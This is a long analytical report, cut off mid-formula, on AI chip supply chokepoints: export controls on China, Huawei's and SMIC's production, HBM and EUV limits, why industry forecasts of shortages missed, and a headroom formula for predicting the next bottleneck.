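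The threshold is low for training but not negligible. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a company would have to rent from at least three unconnected data centres to get as much without triggering the rule. It could serve many users that way but couldn't easily combine the chips for one training run. The Bureau was worried about resale from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

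Enforcing the controls is harder than calculating a chip's total processing performance (TPP). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that chip controls rely on officials to check how buyers use chips after the sale and to detect resale through third countries, but don't give them the means to do either. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

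### China's replacements

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Part of the gap probably comes from the dies that TSMC had made, which let Huawei finish more chips than SMIC's factories alone could supply. Kessler also had a reason to prefer a low number, because he was defending the controls.

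SMIC's yields are poor but have improved. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that almost 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, twice the share of a year earlier. An Ascend die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 40 per cent, 32 work, enough for sixteen 910Cs, which use two dies each. If a quarter of these fail in packaging, 12 are left. Making a million 910Cs a year would take about 7,000 wafers a month. Analysts put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 at several times that, although phone processors use some of it.

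Memory was the tighter limit. The same million chips would need 8 million stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis expected China's CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. The stockpile from before the ban could fill the gap for a while, but Huawei had already used much of it. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. The version planned for early 2026 would have a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's, and the version planned for late 2026 would have 4 terabytes a second. Huawei didn't say how many it could make.

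SMIC has also advanced beyond 7 nanometres. In December 2025 TechInsights found that it had made a Huawei phone processor on a denser process, though still not as dense as TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Each further advance without EUV requires more exposures, which makes defects more likely.

China's work on EUV is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it hadn't made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took much longer than that to get from a prototype to volume production. The Chinese team knows that the design works and can study ASML's older machines, but it has to find substitutes for Zeiss's mirrors and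 many other parts.

### China's own controls

China has responded by restricting exports of materials. It banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after the HBM rule came into force. The direct damage was probably small. The US Geological Survey had estimated a few weeks earlier that a total ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of GDP.

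Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals are used in strong magnets for motors, including those in cars and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks several car factories outside China had to stop production. The United States responded in May by restricting chip-design software, then lifted the restriction in early July as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

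Both governments escalated that autumn. In September the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the American trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in chips at 14 nanometres or below. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that, after Trump met President Xi in South Korea, China suspended these measures and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. In return, the Bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China had used a chokepoint in materials to win a concession on American export controls.

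In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology that is already public. American companies don't depend on these technologies as they do on rare earths, so the controls give China less leverage. But they could make it harder for Chinese companies to train or run their best models in foreign data centres, which the American rule on renting also restricts.

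### Less computing power, or faster replacement

Supporters of the controls point to how few chips China makes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output that year had about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and expected this to fall to 2 per cent by 2027. Chinese developers have also complained of shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2026 *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

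McGuire's comparison doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies would not have bought all of Nvidia's output. China used to account for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it had kept that share, Huawei's output, at 5 per cent of Nvidia's, would have replaced between a fifth and a quarter of what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. These companies also had H20s, rented chips and smuggled ones, so the shortage, though real, was smaller than Huawei's output alone suggests.

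Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. Nvidia's chips were better, and switching to another supplier meant paying a large one-off cost to rewrite software. Chinese companies had a reason to pay that cost once the controls made Nvidia's chips scarce or unreliable to order, and they won't get the money back if the controls end. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Huang wants to sell chips in China, but a fall in market share would be expected when a government restricts a company's best products.

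China would have tried to replace foreign chips in any case. The Bureau noted in the HBM rule that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, and the state's main chip investment fund dates from 2014. But in the same rule, the Bureau described new research programmes, factories and funding for Chinese toolmakers as responses to the existing controls. The controls probably increased an effort already under way, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them.

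The results also differ by component. China already had capable chip designers in 2022, so a ban on Nvidia's chips mostly gave them more sales. It had no source of EUV machines in 2019, and in late 2025 it still had no EUV machine that could make chips. HBM falls in between, because CXMT already made ordinary DRAM but needed time to learn to stack it.

China's treatment of the H20 is some of the better evidence for the critics. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the chip, citing security concerns, even though China's own AI companies wanted it. The regulators would have had less reason to do this if they had thought Huawei could never replace Nvidia.

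## Why the forecasts missed

Someone identified each of the main AI hardware constraints before or soon after it took hold. Very few people put a date and a quantity on a coming shortage, and those who did were usually far off.

### Who named which part, and when

Supply-chain analysts, such as those at CSET and SemiAnalysis, traced which companies made what. Industry analysts forecast sales and factory capacity for investors and chip companies. AI forecasters estimated how much computing power future AI systems would use, and regulators chose what to restrict.

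Two warnings came in 2024. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that his firm had been warning about memory in 2024, because reasoning models have long contexts, which require large key-value caches. In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of the limits on AI training until 2030, which covered power, packaging and HBM.

| Part | Supply-chain analysts | Industry analysts | AI forecasters | Regulators |
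|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | SemiAnalysis, July 2023, during the shortage: sold out until early 2024. Date only | March 2023 forecast in Bajarin: $10 to $15 billion of extra demand within two years. Date and quantity, far too low | Lohn and Musser, January 2022: past trend would use all supply by December 2025. Date and quantity, supply overstated | United States, October 2022: limits on chip performance. Neither |
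| Lithography | CSET, 2019 and 2021: a single supplier of EUV machines. Neither. Patel, March 2026: the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Date and quantity | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021: equipment concentrated by region. Neither | None: the main models used chip prices or total chip output | Netherlands, 2019: no more EUV licences for China. Neither |
| Packaging | CSET, 2021: a limit on chip performance. Neither. SemiAnalysis, July 2023, during the shortage: capacity figures. Quantity only | August 2023 forecast in Bajarin: little risk of a bottleneck after 2024. Date and quantity, both wrong | Epoch AI, August 2024: capacity growing 30 to 100% a year. Date and quantity | White House, June 2021: dependence on Asia. Neither |
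| HBM | SemiAnalysis, 2024, by Patel's account: long contexts need more memory. Neither | 2024 model in Bajarin: memory sales flat after 2025. Date and quantity, no shortage expected | Epoch AI, August 2024: nearly sold out until 2026. Date and quantity | United States, December 2024: limit on memory bandwidth. Neither |

Regulators and the CSET researchers wanted to know what they could deny to China, so it is unfair to fault them for not predicting when a shortage would occur. The forecasts failed worst on packaging, where nobody in the table warned of a shortage before it began in 2023. They did better on memory, which SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both drew attention to in 2024, before the price of ordinary DRAM began to rise sharply in May 2025.

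### Demand was the bigger error

The August 2023 packaging forecast was too low on capacity by a factor of two to three, depending on which later estimate one uses. Errors about demand were larger. Bajarin describes a model from June 2023 in which sales of AI computing chips would grow from $43 billion that year to $125 billion in 2027. In the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in April 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in $75.2 billion. (That figure includes complete systems and networking equipment, so the two aren't quite comparable.)

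The model assumed growth of about 31 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows Nvidia's AI sales jumping in 2023 and then growing steadily at around 70 per cent a year. Over four years, that difference would make a forecast too low by a factor of almost three, even if its starting point were right.

Capacity is easier to predict than demand because factories take years to build and outsiders can see the land purchases, permits and construction. Demand for AI computing depended on how people would use models that didn't exist yet. Bajarin thinks that most analysts underestimated how much computing AI agents would need, and that many still do.

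Suppliers also planned for less demand than the AI labs expected. Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic know what they need, but Nvidia builds a little less than that, its suppliers build a little less again, and some prepare for only half. If four companies in a row each plan for 90 per cent of what their customer asks for, the last one prepares for 66 per cent of the original demand. He says people in the supply chain keep telling SemiAnalysis that its forecasts are too high, concede afterwards that the forecasts were right, and then call the next year's too high as well.

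### What the models left out

Many forecasts covered the AI chip and treated everything around it as a detail. In Bajarin's networking example, a June 2023 forecast put sales of switches for AI data centres at $8.5 billion in 2027, and a forecast eleven months later put them at $15.2 billion. A May 2024 model put worldwide data-centre spending in 2027 at $500 billion, but Bajarin now expects seven companies alone to spend $1.18 trillion. The higher figures are also forecasts, so they don't yet prove the earlier ones wrong. But a model that left out packaging, memory and power couldn't have predicted chokepoints in them, even if it had been right about chips.

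AI forecasters also measured computing power almost entirely by how much arithmetic chips could do. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s needed to do the same amount of arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100 but has 3.6 times as much HBM. Each H100-equivalent in a B300 therefore uses about 1.6 times as much memory as an actual H100, an increase that a count of H100-equivalents doesn't show. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the four big designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13 to 14 per cent.

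Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how much useful work a chip can do. According to Patel, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two or three times the arithmetic speed of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but are about twenty times better at running the DeepSeek and Kimi models at 100 tokens a second, largely because the connections between chips are faster. Export-control officials made a similar mistake by relying on arithmetic speed when they approved the H20.

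AI was also a small part of very large markets, so its growth hardly showed in the totals. Bajarin describes a January 2024 model that forecast chip sales of $645 billion in 2024 and $718 billion in 2025. Actual sales were $630.5 billion and $795.6 billion. At the end of 2024 the model would have looked nearly right, even though AI companies were already short of packaging and HBM.

Even AI's own share of leading-edge wafers could mislead forecasters. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 11 per cent of these wafers in both 2024 and 2025, so someone tracking that percentage would have seen no trend before the designers moved to the 3-nanometre process together.

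### What outsiders couldn't see

Outsiders such as Epoch AI could only estimate how much packaging capacity TSMC had. Firms like SemiAnalysis have better data, but they charge for it. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis answered "Buy my data" when an interviewer asked how much data-centre capacity Google would have by the end of 2027.

Private data would have helped, but companies that knew their own orders also misjudged demand. Patel says Google raised its planned TPU production several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had seen its need for chips before Google saw its own. When Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026. On this account, Google sold chips that it soon wanted for itself. Patel inferred the account from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and some of the motives are guesses.

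CNAS suggests another reason orders were too small. A company that expects to run out of electricity won't buy chips it can't plug in, so chipmakers see less demand and build less. This makes sense, but CNAS doesn't estimate how many orders companies held back. Google's experience suggests otherwise, since by Patel's account it couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres and had to install Nvidia GPUs.

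Fear of running out of money may have mattered more. Patel says Anthropic signed up for less computing than it thought it could use, because it might go bankrupt if revenue came late. Revenue instead came early, rising from $9 billion a year to $30 billion in about four months by CNAS's figures, and Anthropic had to look for capacity at cloud companies it would previously have avoided.

### Double ordering and the caution that followed

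Chip manufacturers had recently learned to distrust their customers' orders. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled orders because they expected a recession. By the time demand recovered, other buyers had taken their factory capacity. CNAS cites an estimate that this cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021, with expensive cars left unfinished for lack of chips worth a few dollars. The US Commerce Department found in January 2022 that the typical chip buyer had less than five days' stock of important chips, down from 40 days in 2019.

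Buyers responded by ordering more than they needed, sometimes from several suppliers at once:

*order placed = amount needed ÷ share of the order that the buyer expects to receive*

A company that needs 100 chips a month and expects to receive 60 per cent of its order will ask for 167. If the manufacturer then expands and delivers all 167, the buyer has 67 spare chips and orders only 33 the next month. Its orders have fallen by 80 per cent, although it still uses 100 chips a month.

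Something like this happened across the industry in 2022. Memory makers suffered most, and Micron alone lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. TSMC stayed profitable but had idle production lines. CNAS finds that TSMC and the big memory makers had lower capital spending in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. TSMC's fell from about $36 billion to about $30 billion a year. CNAS concludes that this caution directly contributed to the shortage of 2026.

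It doesn't follow that the caution was a mistake. A manufacturer has to choose its capacity before it knows demand, and both too much and too little are costly. In operations research, the standard rule for this choice is to keep adding capacity until:

*chance that capacity is enough = profit lost per missing wafer ÷ (profit lost per missing wafer + cost of an idle wafer)*

Suppose a chipmaker earns $8,000 on each extra wafer it sells and loses $6,000 on each wafer's worth of capacity that stands idle. It should build enough capacity to have a 57 per cent chance of meeting all demand, which leaves a 43 per cent chance of a shortage. Suppose also that its customer turns each wafer into 15 AI chips and makes $25,000 on each chip, so a missing wafer costs the customer $375,000. If the customer had to pay for idle capacity itself, it would want enough to meet all demand 98 per cent of the time.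 The wafer figures are invented, but Nvidia's margins are much larger than TSMC's. A shortage can therefore be very expensive for the AI industry even when every manufacturer has made a sensible choice.

This suggests that customers could remedy the problem by taking on more of the risk. Patel says that Nvidia offered TSMC non-cancellable orders, and perhaps deposits, much earlier than Google or Amazon did. He thinks this helps explain why Nvidia got most of the 3-nanometre supply.

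Cutting investment in 2023 was a reasonable hedge. Memory makers were losing money, TSMC's sales were falling, and two recent GPU booms had ended in a glut. The memory makers' caution in 2024 is harder to defend, because by that spring Micron and SK Hynix had sold out their HBM for the year and most of it for 2025. They could have built cleanrooms first and waited until they were surer of demand to order the machines, which make up most of a factory's cost. A cleanroom begun in mid-2024 might have been ready in 2026. Instead, Patel says, it took about a year for the need for memory to show up in prices and another three to six months for companies to start building.

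TSMC has a better excuse, because it still had spare 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and new wafer factories would have looked premature in 2024. CNAS reports that in January 2026 C.C. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and said investing carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC.

Caution may do more harm as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing scale adds about a year between deciding to build and finishing. Companies must therefore commit larger sums based on forecasts further into the future.

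### Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. It considered four possible limits: power, chips, training data and the unavoidable delays in passing data through a large model. For power and chips, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the share one company might get, then calculated the largest training run that share would allow.

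Their power calculation started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long:

*power needed = 27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = about 5.6 gigawatts*

The forecasters estimated that a single site could provide 1 to 5 gigawatts and a network of sites 2 to 45. Power would allow training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations, and chips would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. They concluded that power would probably be the first limit and chip production the second, but the two ranges overlap so much that this ranking was only a best guess.

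| Measure | August 2024 study | Later estimate | Source of later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2025 | 43,000 to 70,000, at its growth rates | 65,000 to 75,000 | Epoch AI |
| Largest AI data centre | 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | About 1.1 gigawatts | Epoch AI |
| Power for AI data centres | About 30 gigawatts in the US by 2030 | About 30 gigawatts for all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
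| H100-equivalents | 100 million for one training run by 2030 | About 20 million sold in total by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Largest known training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |

The packaging estimate has held up well, with growth near the top of the range. The chip estimate now looks cautious. If one company owned a fifth of the world's AI chips and used 80 per cent of them for a single run, the world would need 625 million H100-equivalents for that run to use 100 million. To reach that total from 20 million, the world's stock would have to double every year until 2030, and in 2025 it tripled. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

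The power estimate was probably too low. The comparison in the table isn't exact, because one figure covers the United States and the other the world, and some chips sold in 2025 weren't running yet. But Epoch AI itself later took part in a study that put American AI power capacity at more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

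The study was most clearly wrong about wafers, which the researchers judged unlikely to be the main limit. They calculated that two million H100s would use about 5 per cent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity in 2024, but left out Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips. Epoch AI's later figure of 11 per cent includes those chips and is a share of a larger total, which also covers 3-nanometre wafers.

The starting share makes a big difference. If AI's use of wafers grows by 60 per cent a year and total supply by 12 per cent, both within the study's ranges, a 5 per cent share in 2024 would become 43 per cent by 2030, and an 11 per cent share would become 93 per cent. The researchers recognised that Nvidia might outbid Apple and come to dominate TSMC's best production lines, but they left this out of their main forecast and assumed that AI would get about 20 per cent of the wafers.

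Even with the right share, the forecasters would have expected wafers to run short near the end of the decade, because they treated all leading-edge processes as one supply. They asked whether a certain training run would be possible in 2030. A part can be scarce in 2026 and plentiful by 2030, so a good answer gives little warning of earlier shortages.

### Shortages that didn't happen

It is easy to pick out the correct warnings afterwards and forget the others. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, where two companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made about half the world's chip-grade neon. The lasers in older lithography machines are filled mostly with neon, and even the most advanced chips need those machines for many of their layers. Both companies stopped production within weeks. Neon prices rose several-fold, but no major chip factory had to shut down.

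Chipmakers had stocks of neon, recycled more of it and found other suppliers. By October 2022 SK Hynix was getting 40 per cent of its neon from within South Korea. Some companies had already reduced their dependence on Ukraine after the price jumped in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. The warnings about neon may have helped to prevent a shortage.

In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for sales of three chipmaking and display materials to South Korea. It made around 90 per cent of the world's supply of two of them. Analysts feared that Samsung and SK Hynix would have to stop production, but neither company did. They used their stocks and looked for other suppliers, and Japan approved some exports within weeks. The episode shows that a large market share can overstate a country's power, though a total ban would have been a harder test.

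Another forecast failed in a situation similar to that of late 2026. In April 2022 Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said the chip shortage would last into 2024, partly because manufacturers couldn't get enough chipmaking machines. Three months later Intel reported that its quarterly revenue had fallen by 22 per cent, as people bought fewer PCs. The machines were scarce, as Gelsinger said, but he was wrong about the shortage because he hadn't expected demand to drop.

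Electricity is harder to classify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay series that power would be the binding constraint. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this as a success because the prediction later became the industry's consensus. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also identified power as the binding constraint in 2025, but that December, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* called the argument overstated.

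The disagreement continued in 2026. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that energy still limits construction, because America has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centres. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that almost half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 has been delayed or cancelled. Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new American capacity that year, so he and the NYU DRI paper disagree even on how much is under way.

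Difficulty getting power delayed many projects, so the warnings had merit. But people who expected power to remain the main limit underestimated how much companies would pay to get around the grid. A delayed building also doesn't reduce the number of AI chips in use if the owner can install them elsewhere.

Neon and the Japanese materials didn't run short when their supply was interrupted, because factories could store them, recycle them or buy them elsewhere. Packaging, HBM and leading-edge wafers did run short, because demand grew faster than companies could build factories. These few examples can't give a reliable rate of false alarms, and a longer interruption might have caused a shortage. Still, they are a reason to give more weight to a warning about slow factory construction than to one about a cheap material.

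### Which misses were avoidable

Nobody could have predicted from public information when the GPU shortage of 2023 would begin. The timing depended on how many people would use ChatGPT, and Nvidia's sales had been flat for a year. But analysts could have noticed that TSMC had very little CoWoS capacity and that any jump in AI chip orders would exhaust it.

The memory shortage was much easier to foresee, because the makers' full order books and the number of wafers HBM takes were public knowledge a year before DRAM prices jumped. The size of the price rise was harder to predict, because a small error in estimating demand leads to a large error in the price forecast.

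Analysts could also have anticipated the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, since they knew about Rubin more than a year in advance. If they had added up the wafers that each planned chip would need on each process, they would have seen that the spare capacity of early 2025 was temporary.

The error in the August 2023 packaging forecast was only partly avoidable. Analysts could have allowed for the empty space at Zhunan and for larger packages, but they couldn't have known how much AI computing people would want in 2025. With better analysis, they could have worked out which part was likely to run short next, but the year of the shortage would still have depended on demand.

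## How to forecast the next chokepoint

To predict a shortage of a part, forecasters can compare how long AI companies can keep outbidding other buyers for it with how long suppliers need to add capacity. A shortage is likely if AI companies run out of supply to take from other buyers before new factories open. Identifying who could cut off the part requires different evidence. By this method, memory factories are the most likely bottleneck from 2027 to 2030, while ASML's EUV machines remain the strongest chokepoint.

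The method has seven steps:

1. List the parts that go into a gigawatt of AI chips, with the amount of each.
2. Find each part's total capacity, how fast it is growing and what share AI uses.
3. Estimate when AI will have taken all the supply that other buyers will give up.
4. Compare that date with the time it takes to add capacity.
5. Check whether chip designers could use something else.
6. Watch prices, prepayments and contract lengths for signs that buyers expect a shortage.
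7. Write down a prediction with a date, a quantity and a probability.

### The parts in a gigawatt

AI companies plan data centres by electrical power, so a gigawatt is a convenient unit. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The 3-nanometre figure fits an estimate by Chiam and colleagues that about 109,000 wafers meant for phones could make 700,000 Rubin GPUs instead. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs. A gigawatt would then provide 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of host processors, networking and cooling, which is plausible. But both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so the match shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

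The list soon goes out of date. Chiam and colleagues write that Rubin has 50 per cent more HBM than Nvidia's first Blackwell chips, and that its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have roughly four times as much as Rubin. Each host processor also comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, up from 512. A forecaster who multiplied the memory in today's chips by the number of chips expected in 2028 would greatly underestimate demand for memory.

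The list should also go back several steps in the supply chain, because wafers need EUV machines, which in turn need mirrors. Akimitsu cites research finding that the usual measures understate countries' exposure to foreign suppliers because the suppliers' own suppliers are easy to overlook.

### The headroom test

A short formula estimates how many years of headroom AI has left:

*T = ln(s\* ÷ s₀) ÷ ln(d ÷ g)*

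Here *s₀* is AI's present share of the part's supply, and *s\** is the share at which other buyers stop giving up supply to AI. AI's use grows by a factor of *d* each year and total supply by a factor of *g*, so *d* = 2 means AI's use doubles every year. AI's share therefore grows by a factor of *d ÷ g* each year. After *T* years it is *s₀* × (*d ÷ g*)^*T*, and setting this equal to *s\** and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the formula. A part is at risk if *T* is shorter than its lead time.

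Take leading-edge logic in 2025, when Epoch AI put AI's share at about 12 per cent. Suppose that AI's use doubles every year, that supply grows by 20 per cent, and that AI can eventually outbid everyone else for every wafer:

*T = ln(1 ÷ 0.12) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.2) = 2.12 ÷ 0.51 = about 4.2 years*

Counting from mid-2025, AI would use up its headroom in late 2029. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and that planning and building a new one takes four to five. The late 2029 forecast would therefore have been a reason to start new factories in 2025, but nobody relying on it would have expected the shortage that began in early 2026.

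### Why the test warned too late

Measured growth rates would have made the warning even later. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, so supply grew by a factor of 1.53, much faster than the assumed 1.2. On the same estimates AI's share rose from 7.1 to 10 per cent, which means that its use grew by a factor of 2.16. These rates give a *T* of 6.2 years. (Epoch AI has also published a share of about 11 per cent for both years. In that case *d* equals *g*, and AI never uses up its headroom.)

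Most of the error comes from counting 3- and 5-nanometre wafers as one supply. AI used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers for 2025 chips, while the world made about 1.42 million 3-nanometre wafers that year. If every AI chip had moved to 3 nanometres at once, AI's share would have been 28 per cent, and *T* would have been 2.5 years. This estimate is still rough, because it ignores that AI chips would have needed fewer 3-nanometre wafers, which fit more circuitry, but also leaves out host processors and networking chips.

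Other buyers also stopped giving up wafers to AI long before AI had them all. The 3-nanometre lines were full in 2026 with AI's share just under 60 per cent. Patel says TSMC preferred to supply Amazon's ordinary server processors rather than its AI chips, because it expected demand for the server processors to be steadier. If *s\** is 60 per cent, *T* falls to 1.5 years and the predicted date moves to the end of 2026, less than a year late. Nobody could have known in 2025 that 60 per cent was the right figure, but 100 per cent was clearly too high for a manufacturer that wants to keep its other customers.

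| Part and starting year | s₀ | s\* | d | g | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading-edge logic, 2025, assumed growth | 12% | 100% | 2 | 1.2 | 4.2 years |
| All leading-edge logic, 2025, measured growth | 12% | 100% | 2.16 | 1.53 | 6.2 years |
| 3-nanometre wafers, 2025, if all AI chips moved | 28% | 100% | 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 years |
| The same, if other buyers kept 40% | 28% | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 years |
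| HBM, 2024, growth measured afterwards | 66% | 100% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 years |

The test works well for HBM, but only in hindsight. Starting from the middle of 2024, it gives a date of autumn 2025, and the four big American designers did use 97 per cent of supply in the last quarter of 2025. But their share stayed between 64 and 68 per cent during 2024, partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling, so the trend at the time showed no sign of a chokepoint. A forecaster would have had to estimate *d* from Nvidia's plans to put much more HBM in each chip.

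The formula doesn't work for packaging, because there were almost no non-AI buyers to outbid. After early 2025, TSMC's capacity grew faster than AI's use of it. That makes *d ÷ g* less than one, so the formula gives no future date, yet packaging was limiting TSMC's customers again by July 2026. For a part that only AI uses, comparing planned chips with planned capacity works better.

Electricity is an extreme case of drawing the market too broadly. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites a projection of 6.7 to 12 per cent for 2028. Even if their share kept growing fast enough to match the 12 per cent projection, it would take almost 16 years to reach 100 per cent. But a data centre in Virginia can't use spare power in Texas, and often the bottleneck is its connection to the grid. The test would have to cover one region's grid, or one type of equipment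 such as large transformers.

### Lead times and substitutes

Estimates of lead time differ mainly in what they include. Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one, and that Amazon has finished a data centre in eight months. Epoch AI includes planning and permits, and estimates four to five years for a factory and one to two for a data centre. A forecaster should also add the time suppliers take to believe in the demand, which Patel says was another 15 to 18 months for memory.

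A good enough substitute can make a long lead time harmless. Patel's interviewer suggested that if EUV machines ran short, chip designers could go back to 7-nanometre processes, which don't need them. Nvidia's A100 was made with such a process, and a Blackwell chip does only about three times as much arithmetic at the same precision. Part of that gain came from better design, which designers could reuse in a new 7-nanometre chip.

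Patel thinks companies might do this if they were desperate enough, but he expects the loss to be much larger than the arithmetic implies. Large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, for example, served one of its models on groups of 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. If each chip is less powerful, the model needs more chips and spends more time sending data between them. Chips from old factories are therefore a better substitute for newer chips when running small models than when running the largest ones.

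The same caution applies to memory that phone and PC buyers give up. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent fall in consumer device sales would free about 7 per cent of 2026 DRAM demand. Measured in gigabytes, that is nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers would yield extra HBM equal to only 20 to 27 per cent of HBM demand.

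### Prices, prepayments and contract lengths

Prices are a good signal of a shortage only where sellers let them rise. Memory makers do, but TSMC has held its wafer prices fairly steady, and Patel says ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved. He expects an EUV machine to cost about $400 million by 2028, up from $150 million for the first ones, but also to do more than twice as much. A forecaster who waits for EUV prices to jump could therefore miss a shortage.

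Rental prices can show that computing is scarce without showing which part is causing the shortage. Patel had seen AI companies pay $2.40 an hour to rent H100s for two or three years, when running one costs about $1.40 an hour, including the purchase price spread over five years. Old chips normally get cheaper as new ones arrive, so the price was strong evidence of a shortage.

Prepayments are more specific. By March 2026 Google had put down deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel. Google loses money if it doesn't need the turbines, so the deposits are better evidence than a speech about power shortages or ordinary orders, which customers often inflate.

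Longer contracts show that buyers expect scarcity to last. In March Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term commitments and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. By October some of ASML's customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). A long contract can still mislead if the buyer can cancel it or renegotiate the amount, so the penalties for doing so matter as much as the contract's length.

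### How many EUV machines a gigawatt needs

Patel combined several of these steps in March 2026 to estimate how many AI chips the world's EUV machines could support. He counts a pass each time a machine exposes one wafer. A gigawatt of AI chips requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, each needing about 20 passes, or about 1.1 million passes altogether. Adding the memory and the 5-nanometre wafers brings the total to about 2 million passes per gigawatt.

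*machines per gigawatt = passes per gigawatt ÷ (wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × uptime)*

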